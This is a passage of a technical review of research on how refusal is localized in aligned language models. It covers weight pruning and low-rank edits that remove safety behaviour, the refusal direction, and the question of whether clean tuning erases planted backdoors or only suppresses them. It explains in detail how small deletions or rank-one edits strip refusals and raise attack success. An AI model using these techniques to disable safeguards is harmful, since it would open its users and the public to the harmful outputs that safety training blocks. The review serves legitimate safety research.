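# Sparse and Low-Rank Localization of Safety-Critical Weights in Aligned Language Models

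## Aligned models, backdoors and what it means to localize a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, including harmful passages, which leaves it able to continue almost any text of the kinds it was trained on. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers fine-tune chat models to help with innocuous requests and refuse harmful ones (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). Researchers call such a model aligned, and they call the part of fine-tuning that teaches refusal safety training.

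Safety training adjusts the pretrained weights, but nothing in that procedure guarantees that it deletes what the network had learned about, for example, committing fraud. It may only add something that gets in the way of using that knowledge. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, traced this addition to about 3 percent of the weights of Llama 2 chat models, and Arditi and colleagues tied refusal to one direction in the activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes a text). These are localization claims, meaning that they tie a behaviour to a small part of a network. A similar question arises for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model, and for the further training meant to remove them.

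### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; every layer reads from it by a linear projection and adds a result back. Each layer holds an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). With h for the stream as it enters the layer, and leaving out a step that rescales the vector, the update is:

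h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus the output of every block so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal computations of networks, calls this sum central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions. A researcher can remove a single term and observe how the output changes. But later blocks take the altered stream as input and their own outputs change as a result, so the effect of removing a block is rarely just the loss of its own term.

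Attention moves information between token positions. An attention block contains many heads. In each head, the query and key matrices determine how much weight every earlier position gets, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies from those positions and how it writes the result into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads act independently and that their outputs add up.

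The MLP block works on one position at a time. Its hidden units are the neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, using its input weights, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. It then adds a fixed vector, its output weights, to the stream in proportion to the result. Many recent models use a gated variant in which each neuron has a second set of input weights. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out that the neurons' contributions are summed in the stream, which makes it hard to attribute a later effect to one neuron. A single neuron also often responds to several unrelated concepts, so deleting it to change one behaviour can damage another.

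A weight is a single number in one of the model's matrices. An ungated neuron in a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has 8,192 weights. Wei and colleagues, however, use "neuron" to mean a single weight.

### Rank, and two ways for an edit to be small

A rank-one matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so all its rows are multiples of that row. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called rank components. Each component has a strength, called its singular value, and acts on its own input direction, which is at right angles to the input directions of the others. The rank of the matrix is the number of components with a singular value above zero.

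Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its SVD has two components:

- strength 4, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2)
- strength 2, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two rank-one components. The first has 2 in every entry and maps the input (1, 1) to (4, 4). The second has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and maps (1, −1) to (2, −2). Deleting the second component changes all four entries of the matrix but affects only one direction of input. The input (1, −1) now gives zero, while (1, 1) still gives (4, 4). Setting the top right entry of the original matrix to zero changes only that entry but affects both directions: (1, 1) now gives (3, 4), and (1, −1) gives (3, −2).

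The first of these edits is low-rank and the second is sparse. A change to a single entry also has rank one, but this stops being true once the changed entries are scattered over many rows and columns. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a realistic size for a real model, has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-one change to it is specified by one column and one row, 8,192 numbers in total, but can alter every entry. Changing every diagonal entry alters only one entry in 4,096, but the change has full rank. Deleting a neuron is both sparse and low-rank, since it zeroes one row of one matrix and one column of another.

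So "refusal is concentrated" can be a claim about sparsity or a claim about rank. The sparse version also depends on the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change what the model does. Such a rotation preserves the rank of an edit but spreads a sparse edit over many entries. A percentage of weights therefore depends partly on the axes that training produced. This is less of a problem for neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and so fixes their axes.

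Low-rank changes are also a standard way to fine-tune. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a pretrained matrix W₀ and train only an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change BA has rank at most r. B starts at zero, so tuning begins from the unchanged model. Afterwards the developer can fold BA into the weights, and the tuned model needs no extra computation when it runs. On GPT-3, with matrices of full rank 12,288, a rank of one or two was enough. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix width and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix, that means training 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the number of entries in the matrix. The success of LoRA shows that a low-rank change can be enough to teach a behaviour, but not that ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such limit, makes a low-rank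 change. A LoRA update is low-rank by construction, whatever it teaches.

### What a localization claim can assert

Suppose somebody claims that a set of parts S carries refusal. The claim may be that refusal disappears without S (necessity), that S alone produces it (sufficiency), or that interfering with S changes little else (specificity). Barez and colleagues give each a score. With M for the refusal rate on harmful prompts, the scores are:

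Necessity = 1 − M(S removed) / M(intact model)

Sufficiency = M(everything except S replaced) / M(intact model)

Specificity = size of the effect on refusal / summed sizes of the effects on refusal and on a set of control behaviours

If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts, but only 19 after S is removed, the necessity score is 0.8. Barez and colleagues rightly want the same measurement on random parts of equal size, since deleting any few percent of a model may do some damage. Researchers can remove S by setting its activations to zero, setting them to their average, or replacing them with activations from a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends the last method, partly because it tends to keep the network closer to its normal working states.

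The sufficiency score is very strict. Much of the literature uses a milder test, which puts the activity of S into a run on a harmless prompt, lets the rest of the network respond, and checks whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues mean this milder kind of sufficiency when they call their direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal, since the rest of the model must still turn the direction into words. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses the more careful term "partial sufficiency" for a result of this type. It also counts a set of parts as specific if matched random interventions fail to reproduce the set's effect, but removing a set that is specific in this sense can easily damage many other abilities.

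A hypothetical model shows how the tests can give different results. Two duplicate attention heads, H1 and H2, each detect harmful topics, and a neuron, N, detects requests for step-by-step instructions. The model refuses when N and at least one of the heads are active, so it will discuss the history of poisoning but will not give a recipe for poison. N also helps the model write ordinary instructions. The intact model refuses all 100 harmful requests in the test and has 70 percent accuracy on ordinary tasks. The harmless prompts all ask for instructions, such as how to bake bread.

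| Part | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after copying its activity in | Ordinary accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 70% |
| H1 and H2 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 70% |
| N | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 45% |

H1 fails the necessity test, because H2 compensates when H1 is removed, but it passes the milder sufficiency test. N is necessary but not sufficient, because it was already active on the bread recipes and cannot cause a refusal without a harmful topic. N is also not very specific. Removing it lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by over a third, yet the formula still gives it a score of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The score depends heavily on which control behaviours are included in the sum. A researcher who removed parts one at a time would report N and miss both heads.

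Real networks contain such duplicates. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when researchers disable the head that normally does the job, in one case compensating for about 70 percent of the loss. They stress that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other.

For refusal, two measurements usually stand in for these scores. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts with which the model complies; if it rises after a part is removed, that part was necessary. Utility is accuracy on ordinary benchmarks; if it changes little, the part was reasonably specific. Wei and colleagues give the model 100 harmful instructions and count an attack as successful when the reply lacks the usual refusal phrases. For utility, they average accuracy on six public tests of reading, reasoning and common sense. Arditi and colleagues note that phrase matching does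 not show whether a reply is coherent or contains anything harmful, so they add a second model that classifies each reply as safe or unsafe. A safety-critical region is then a set of parts whose removal raises ASR and largely spares utility, so it must be necessary and reasonably specific but need not be sufficient for refusal.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out that showing a component is necessary does not reveal what information it carries or why the model needs it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as a worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If an intervention changes refusal, this supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds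 of attack. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one.

### Backdoors, suppression and erasure

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, study image classifiers, where an attacker may add a small patch to some training pictures and relabel them. The trained classifier labels normal pictures correctly but assigns any picture with the patch to the class the attacker chose. In a language model, the trigger might be a rare phrase. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. Researchers who remove a model's refusal behaviour raise ASR, whereas defenders who treat a backdoor try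 to lower it.

Clean tuning is further training of a possibly backdoored model on data free of the trigger behaviour. It includes ordinary instruction tuning and safety training, and the person doing it need not know the trigger or even that a backdoor exists. If the attack success rate (ASR) then falls from near 100 percent to near zero, the behaviour may have been suppressed, meaning that the parts of the model that produced it are still usable, or erased, meaning that relearning it is no easier than for a model that never had it.

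Attack success rate (ASR) alone cannot distinguish a backdoor that has been removed from one that has only been suppressed. A reactivation test can, by briefly retraining both the cleaned model and a model that never had a backdoor on a few examples of the backdoor, then comparing how readily they learn it. Almost any network will learn a backdoor from scratch given enough examples, so relearning is evidence that some of the original remains only if the cleaned model learns more readily than the other. Min and colleagues ran this comparison and found that cleaned models did learn more readily, after every standard defence they tried. They tested fairly small networks on classification tasks, so the result may not carry over to language models.

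### The question

Safety training suppresses behaviour that the pretrained model could produce, and clean tuning, when it works, suppresses a backdoor. Is the change made by clean tuning sparse or low-rank and easy to undo, like the change made by safety training?

Pruning experiments on aligned and backdoored models locate different kinds of weights. Removing the located weights from an aligned model restores the suppressed behaviour, so those weights help suppress it. Pruning defences for backdoored models target the weights that produce the planted behaviour, and successful pruning removes that behaviour. A backdoor that occupies few weights therefore does not imply that the weights suppressing a behaviour are also few. To match the refusal experiments, one would take the difference between a backdoored model's weights before and after clean tuning, and test whether reversing a small part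 of that difference revives the backdoor.

There is some reason to expect safety training and the clean tuning of a backdoored model to have similar effects. In both cases the network already has the behaviour when tuning starts, and the training rewards outputs, with no separate reward for removing mechanisms the network no longer uses. Min and colleagues draw this parallel, citing evidence that fine-tuning changes models only superficially and leaves harmful capabilities in place. But the difference in data could matter a great deal. Safety training usually includes harmful requests, so it acts directly on the behaviour it has to replace. Clean data contain no trigger, so clean tuning affects a backdoor only as a side effect of learning something else, and that effect could well be spread thinly across the whole network.

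## Finding safety-critical weights and ranks by pruning

Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller. They score each weight by how much it matters on a sample of text, then set the lowest-scoring weights to zero. Wei and colleagues used such scores to test whether some weights in an aligned model form a safety-critical region. They scored each weight once on refusals and once on ordinary answers, then deleted the weights that mattered a lot for the refusals and less for the answers. They ran the experiment in 2024 on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 chat (7B and 13B below), because the weights were public and Meta had given these models a lot of safety tuning.

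### Scoring single weights

The method needs two calibration sets, which are small samples of text representing safety and utility. For safety, Wei and colleagues took 420 harmful instructions from the public AdvBench collection and recorded the 7B model's own refusals. For utility, they took ordinary instructions and answers from the public Alpaca-Cleaned training set and filtered out anything related to safety. Each calculation used 128 prompt-response pairs. They also tried a short version of the safety set that kept only the opening judgement of each refusal ("I am sorry"), and it located weights about as well as the full replies did. The method may therefore mostly pick out whatever makes the model open with a refusal, rather than what produces the explanation that follows.

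One of their scores is SNIP, which other researchers had devised in 2019 for ordinary pruning. It starts from the loss L, here minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded response. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which this loss changes as the weight W changes. The SNIP score is the average over the calibration set of

|W × ∂L/∂W|

Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2. Deleting the weight changes it by −0.5, so the loss should rise by about (−0.5) × (−0.2) = 0.1, which is the weight's score. This estimate assumes that the slope of the loss stays constant as the weight goes to zero and that no other weights are deleted. Deleting millions of weights together can therefore change the loss by much more or much less than the sum of their scores.

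SNIP takes the absolute value of each example's effect before averaging, so opposite effects do not cancel. A weight whose deletion would make one refusal less likely and another equally more likely still gets a high score. A high SNIP score on the safety set therefore means that the weight affects refusals, in either direction.

The other score, Wanda, needs no gradient. For the weight in row i and column j of a matrix it is

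|W_ij| × size of input j

where the size of an input is the square root of its summed squares over the response tokens. If an input takes the values 1, 2 and 2 on three tokens, its size is 3, and a weight of 0.5 on that input scores 1.5. A weight of 0.9 on an input of size 1 scores only 0.9. Wanda estimates how much a deletion would change the immediate output of the matrix, whether or not that change affects what the model ends up writing. The weight is the same number on both calibration sets, so its safety and utility scores can differ only through the inputs. Wei and colleagues found in early trials that SNIP did slightly better, and used it for their main results.

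To separate refusal from general ability, they subtract one set of weights from another:

S(p, q) = top q percent for safety, minus top p percent for utility

They rank the weights within each row of a matrix, that is, among weights that feed the same output. Here is a made-up row of eight weights, with the top three on each score as the cut-off:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
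| Safety score | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility score | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The top three weights for safety are {2, 5, 7} and the top three for utility are {1, 5, 7}, so the method deletes only weight 2. Weights 5 and 7 have the highest safety scores, but they stay because they also matter for ordinary answers. The outcome is sensitive to the cut-offs. If the utility list had four places instead of three, it would include weight 2 and the method would delete nothing from this row.

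### Scoring ranks

The ordinary SVD splits a matrix using nothing but the numbers in it. ActSVD, which Wei and colleagues introduced, also takes account of the data. They collect the inputs X that reach a matrix W while the model processes the responses in a calibration set, multiply to get the outputs WX, and compute the SVD of those outputs. This gives a list of output directions, ordered by how much of the total output lies along each. With the top r directions as the columns of a matrix U, the reduced weight matrix is

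Ŵ = UUᵀW

Multiplying an output by UUᵀ projects it onto the chosen directions, keeping the part that lies along them and dropping the rest. By a standard theorem on SVD, no other matrix of rank r or less reproduces the original outputs on that calibration set with a smaller summed squared error.

Running ActSVD on the safety set gives a projection Πs, and running it on the utility set gives a projection Πu. The edit is then

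ΔW = (I − Πu) Πs W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Reading from the right, W produces an output, Πs keeps the part along the safety directions, and I − Πu drops whatever part of that lies along utility directions. Subtracting ΔW from W removes what is left.

For a three-dimensional example, let W be the identity matrix, so that every output equals its input. Suppose that ordinary text only produces outputs in the horizontal plane, where the third coordinate is zero, and that refusals produce outputs along (0.6, 0, 0.8), which leans up out of the plane. The edit ΔW then has a single nonzero row, its third, which is (0.48, 0, 0.64). Compare it with deleting the safety direction outright:

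| Original output | After deleting the safety direction outright | After subtracting ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8), a refusal | (0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0), ordinary | (0.64, 0, −0.48) | (1, 0, −0.48) |
| (0, 1, 0), ordinary | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

Outright deletion removes over a third of the first coordinate of the ordinary output (1, 0, 0). Subtracting ΔW instead leaves the part of the output inside the plane unchanged for any input. But it adds a vertical component of −0.48 to the ordinary output, which may well affect later layers. The projection protects ordinary outputs completely only in special cases, such as when the safety directions are perpendicular to the utility directions.

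The rank of ΔW cannot exceed the number of safety directions in Πs, so a developer could store the whole edit as a small LoRA update.

### What the deletions did

Wei and colleagues measured ASR on 100 AdvBench instructions that they had kept out of the calibration set, under three conditions. In the ordinary condition the model got the instruction in its normal chat format. In the suffix condition they appended a string of text that an optimization program had found to defeat refusals. In the sampling condition they drew five random replies and counted a success if any of them complied. The intact 7B model complied with none of the ordinary prompts, and its average accuracy on the six utility tests was 0.58. These are some of the results for models with part of the weights or ranks removed:

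| Model | Removed | ASR, ordinary | ASR, suffix | ASR, sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 7B | at most 6 of 4,096 ranks | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 13B | 0.93% of weights | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 13B | 2.15% of weights | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 13B | at most 120 of 5,120 ranks | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
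| 13B | at most 120 of 5,120 ranks | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Removing under 3 percent of the weights brings ASR close to 1 in all three conditions while accuracy stays above 0.5, but guessing alone would score about 0.375 on average. All six utility tests are multiple choice; three have two options per question and the others normally have four. The fall from 0.58 to 0.51 therefore removes about a third of the 7B model's margin over guessing.

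Smaller deletions barely reduced accuracy but also weakened refusal less. With 0.86 percent of its weights removed, the 7B model kept its full accuracy and still refused 94 of 100 ordinary harmful prompts, but adversarial attacks got past its refusals. The effect is clearest in the 13B model, where adversarial suffixes never worked on the intact version but worked on 82 to 92 percent of the prompts once under 1 percent of the weights were removed. The weight experiments therefore suggest that a very small deletion makes refusal easy to bypass with an attack, while a deletion about three times as large eliminates refusal but noticeably reduces accuracy.

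The paper's clearest result comes from the rank experiment on the 7B model, where an edit of rank six or less to each matrix raised ordinary ASR from zero to 0.71 with no measurable loss of accuracy. The method worked less well on the 13B model. The listed edits that kept accuracy at 0.60 or above reached an ordinary ASR of only 0.30 to 0.41, and the one that reached 0.91 lowered accuracy to 0.52.

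### Why the highest-scoring weights are the wrong ones to delete

Wei and colleagues also tried a simpler method on the 7B model, deleting the weights with the highest safety scores without the subtraction. With both SNIP and Wanda, refusal disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 0.35. Deleting just the top safety rank of each matrix, one out of 4,096, reduced accuracy to 0.38. Both figures are about what guessing would give, so these deletions broke the model.

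The reason is that refusing also requires general language ability. To turn down a request for help with fraud, the model has to parse the request, recognize the topic and write a grammatical reply. The weights that do this score highly on the safety set because refusal requires them, even though they are not specific to it. Phrase matching makes the problem worse because it counts gibberish as compliance. Without the subtraction, the experiment cannot distinguish a model that no longer refuses from one that can no longer write coherently.

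Wei and colleagues compared their method with probing. For each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the head's activity whether an instruction was harmful. About half of the classifiers were more than 95 percent accurate, and the worst was 78 percent accurate. Removing between 10 and 300 of the heads with the best classifiers raised ASR less than the set difference did at any given level of utility.

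High classification accuracy was a poor guide to which heads were safety-critical because nearly every head had it. Harmful and ordinary instructions differ in vocabulary and subject, and traces of that difference spread through the whole network, so a classifier can detect them even in heads that don't affect refusal. When a head does affect refusal, backup heads may compensate for its loss. Deleting a head also removes about two million weights in this model, most of which probably have nothing to do with refusal.

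### Deleting the weights that matter least for refusal

In the reverse experiment, Wei and colleagues deleted increasing numbers of the weights with the lowest safety scores and kept only the results where accuracy stayed above 0.5. As a baseline, they deleted weights at random, which brought the 7B model's accuracy below 0.5 after only 10 percent and also weakened its refusals. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights was far less damaging, and the model's ASR on ordinary harmful prompts stayed close to zero until about 55 percent of its weights were gone.

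Pruning can therefore remove over half of the weights without making the model comply. This fits the idea that refusal depends on only part of the network, though the remaining part is still much larger than the headline 3 percent. Refusal depends on those 3 percent more than ordinary answers do, but they could not produce a refusal by themselves.

These deletions also made the 7B model slightly more resistant to the sampling and suffix attacks. Removing the least safety-relevant ranks helped against sampling too, while the suffix results varied a lot. Wei and colleagues infer that the low-scoring weights may have been undermining safety. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The suffixes were optimized against intact models, so any change to the weights may make them less effective, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge for the rank results. On the 13B model, the gain against sampling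 was small and held only for limited deletions with SNIP and ActSVD, and deleting by Wanda score made the model easier to attack. Multiple-choice tests also wouldn't show whether a pruned model had begun to refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

### How much weight the 3 percent can bear

The headline figure comes from one family of models. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that few strongly aligned models with public weights existed at the time.

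The figure of about 3 percent is also partly a product of the search. The researchers tried a wide grid of cut-offs, plotted the best trade-offs between ASR and accuracy, and showed only settings that removed less than 3 percent of the weights or, on the 7B model, fewer than 100 ranks. The figure is therefore the limit within which they found good settings, and a better method might need far fewer weights. The reported ASRs come from the 100 evaluation prompts, and the best of many settings on those prompts will look a little better than it is. Even for a setting picked in advance, an ASR of 0.71 on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

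The main comparison also lacks a random control, which appears only in the reverse experiment. Those results make it unlikely that deleting a random 2 or 3 percent would raise ordinary ASR to 0.9. But deleting under 1 percent was enough to produce a high ASR in the suffix and sampling conditions, so a matched control would have been useful there.

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) compared phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge with a human reader on 100 replies from each of four models, using harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Phrase matching scored 0.93 on Llama 2, where refusals follow a few fixed templates, but only 0.76 on Llama 3 and 0.70 on Gemma. The GPT-4 judge scored between 0.88 and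 0.98. Phrase matching was therefore a fair choice for Llama 2 but would be a worse one now. However, the comparison used intact models, and the greater danger is that a damaged model gives useless replies, which phrase matching counts as compliance because they contain no refusal. Accuracy of 0.58 makes that unlikely for the six-rank edit, but at 0.51 it is harder to rule out for some of the replies.

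### The same model again, with a low-rank edit made sparse

Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, returned to the 7B model in October 2026. They were interested in hardware faults that corrupt the weights stored on a phone or other device, but their experiments only simulate changes to the weights. Using a Wanda-type score and the set difference, they deleted 2.95 percent of the weights and got an ASR of 91 percent on plain harmful prompts and 97 percent with adversarial suffixes. Accuracy on a compact benchmark fell from 52.2 to 47.1 percent. This is a good replication of the original result with a different score and utility test, although the harmful prompts and phrase matching are the same. Deleting weights from only one type of MLP matrix removed just 0.19 percent of the weights and still produced ASRs of 53 and 56 percent, with accuracy at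 51.6 percent.

They also tested whether the low-rank edit is itself sparse. They computed a version of ΔW for each matrix, ranked all its entries by absolute size across the whole model, and kept only the largest:

| Share of the edit's entries kept | ASR, plain prompts | ASR, suffix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 98% | 49.3% |
| 10% | 71% | 85% | 50.1% |
| 1% | 36% | 25% | 50.7% |
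| 0.1% | 20% | 18% | 51.8% |

A tenth of the entries preserves most of the effect, and Karamat and Chamon conclude that the larger changes matter most. This probably doesn't show that the edit is unusually concentrated. If the entries followed a bell curve, with no special structure, the largest tenth would contain about 44 percent of the edit's total squared size, and the largest hundredth about 8 percent. That alone would roughly explain a steep drop between 10 percent and 1 percent. Showing more would require a comparison with random entries or a shuffled edit, but Karamat and Chamon leave random and magnitude-based baselines to future work.

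The low-rank edit covers nearly all of the model's weights, so a tenth of its entries is close to a tenth of the model. That is over three times as many weights as the set difference deleted, yet the ASR was lower. With about 1 percent of the weights changed, the trimmed edit reached an ASR of 36 percent on plain prompts, while deleting 0.19 percent of the weights in one type of matrix reached 53 percent. On this model, the low-rank edit is compact in rank but not in the number of weights it needs. Refusal seems to have two distinct weak points, one sparse and one low-rank.

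### Newer models

These results come from Llama 2, and other models may be organized differently. Li and colleagues ran SNIP and Wanda on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and both Llama 2 models, using ten different sets of harmful prompts for safety calibration to test whether the located weights depend on the set. They measured overlap as the number of weights selected with all ten sets divided by the number selected with at least one. If the located region is a property of the model rather than of the prompts, the overlap should be close to 1.

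For SNIP, the overlap among all ten sets of selected weights was between 0.28 and 0.46, and it fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 after the utility weights were subtracted. For Wanda, it fell from 0.55–0.72 to 0.25–0.37. Results for the newer models were similar to those for Llama 2. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region, and suggest that there may not be one. However, ten-way overlap is a strict test. If each set were a random 1 percent of the weights, the overlap would be practically zero, so an overlap of 0.15 still points to a substantial common core. The weights outside that core depend on the prompts. When each calibration set covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, sets with more similar prompts led to more similar weights being selected, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77.

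The overlap figures compare which weights the procedures select, but not the effects of deleting them. Several different sets of weights could each be enough to disable refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this. On Llama-3.1-8B, they reduced refusal with the 2024 method and also with a set of weights about 2,600 times smaller. The effects on the model's behaviour were similar, though the 2024 method did somewhat more damage to general ability. This is probably the strongest reason not to treat 3 percent as the size of anything inside the model, since refusal in a newer model can depend on a far smaller set of weights than the older method deleted.

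Orgad and colleagues describe the overlap between the two sets as near zero, at 0.02 percent, but the meaning of that figure depends on how it was calculated. If it is the share of the smaller set that also lies in the larger one, the two sets are almost separate. If it is the number of shared weights divided by the number of distinct weights in the two sets combined, which is how they measure overlap elsewhere in the paper, the difference in size alone caps it at about 0.04 percent. In that case, around half of the smaller set lies inside the larger, and the 2024 method had found many of the right weights along with a great many others.

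Most of their paper concerns the opposite kind of weight, which helps a model write harmful replies once something has bypassed its refusals. They found these weights by keeping the sign of the SNIP score, which separates weights that make a harmful reply more likely from those that make it less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, deleting roughly 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful compliance under several attacks. The pruned models kept most of their general ability. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the models refused too much.

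Orgad and colleagues used better controls than the 2024 work. They deleted the next-ranked weights and, separately, random weights matched for matrix and magnitude, and neither deletion reproduced the effect. The same method failed to isolate factual knowledge, so it does not find a separable set of weights for every target. They also judged replies with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 and gives low scores to replies that do not refuse but contain nothing usable. They claim only that the weights are necessary, since a model reduced to these weights alone would collapse. The deletion did not erase the model's knowledge, because fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, though some of the new replies had the form of a harmful answer without the substance.

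Training appears to cause this concentration. In the same study, the weights responsible for harmful replies were easier to separate from general ability in aligned models than in their pretrained versions. Orgad and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through successive stages of training. A separation that did not depend on refusal appeared only with preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer one of two candidate replies. Different training might therefore spread a behaviour across more weights.

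Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried to do this for refusal. They used a published attack that prunes neurons, by which they mean single units of an MLP's input matrices, over five rounds. They applied it to four models released in 2024 and 2025 and kept the most harmful reply to each prompt from any round. The average StrongREJECT scores were 0.81 for Llama-3-8B, 0.74 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.71 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.79 for Qwen-3-4B. Refusal in newer and smaller models is evidently still easy to remove by pruning. Gibberish cannot inflate these scores. Taking the most harmful of five replies does inflate them somewhat, but on Llama-3-8B most single rounds averaged between 0.66 and 0.69.

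Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then switched off the located neurons a few at a time while training the model to refuse without them, and switched them back on at the end. The attack, which searched the retrained models again for neurons to remove, now scored 0.11 on Llama-3-8B, 0.13 on Qwen-3-4B, 0.23 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.33 on Llama-3.2-3B. A second pruning attack, which selects neurons differently, fell from 0.84 to 0.03 on Llama-3-8B but only from 0.89 to 0.44 on Qwen-3-4B, so the retraining did not remove the weakness in every model. They exclude fine-tuning attacks from their threat model, and a refusal that no longer depends on a few neurons may still be easy to train away.

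## The refusal direction as a rank-one change to the weights

Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal in a model's activations instead of its weights. In each of 13 chat models, they found one direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Deleting it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Deleting the direction is mathematically the same as a particular edit to the weights, so it can be compared with the pruning experiments.

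### Finding the direction

A chat model receives each request inside a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. By the time the model reaches the template tokens after the request, it has processed the whole request but has not yet started to answer. Arditi and colleagues took their measurements at these tokens. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at every layer, and computed for each layer and token position

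r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

This is called the difference in means. Averaging reduces the effect of details specific to single prompts, and subtracting cancels what the two groups have in common, such as being instructions in English. If the average activation is (7, 9) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, then r = (6, 8). Dividing r by its length, 10, gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

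A model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request has 160 candidate directions. To choose among them, the researchers tested each candidate on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. Since a given model opens most of its refusals with the same word or two, they could estimate the chance of a refusal from the probability of those opening tokens, without generating whole replies. They chose the candidate whose deletion reduced this estimate most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions:

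- Adding the candidate had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless prompts.
- Deleting it had to leave the output on harmless prompts almost unchanged.
- It had to come from the first four fifths of the layers, because a direction near the output might simply encode the word "I" in "I cannot".

The chosen direction is therefore the best of many candidates at switching refusal off, among those that can also switch it on. Its success on new prompts shows that such a direction exists, and Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof. Some models met the conditions by a much wider margin than others. Adding the direction raised the average log-odds of refusing a harmless prompt (zero means even odds) to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B.

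### Deleting it and adding it

To delete the direction from an activation x, the researchers subtract the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

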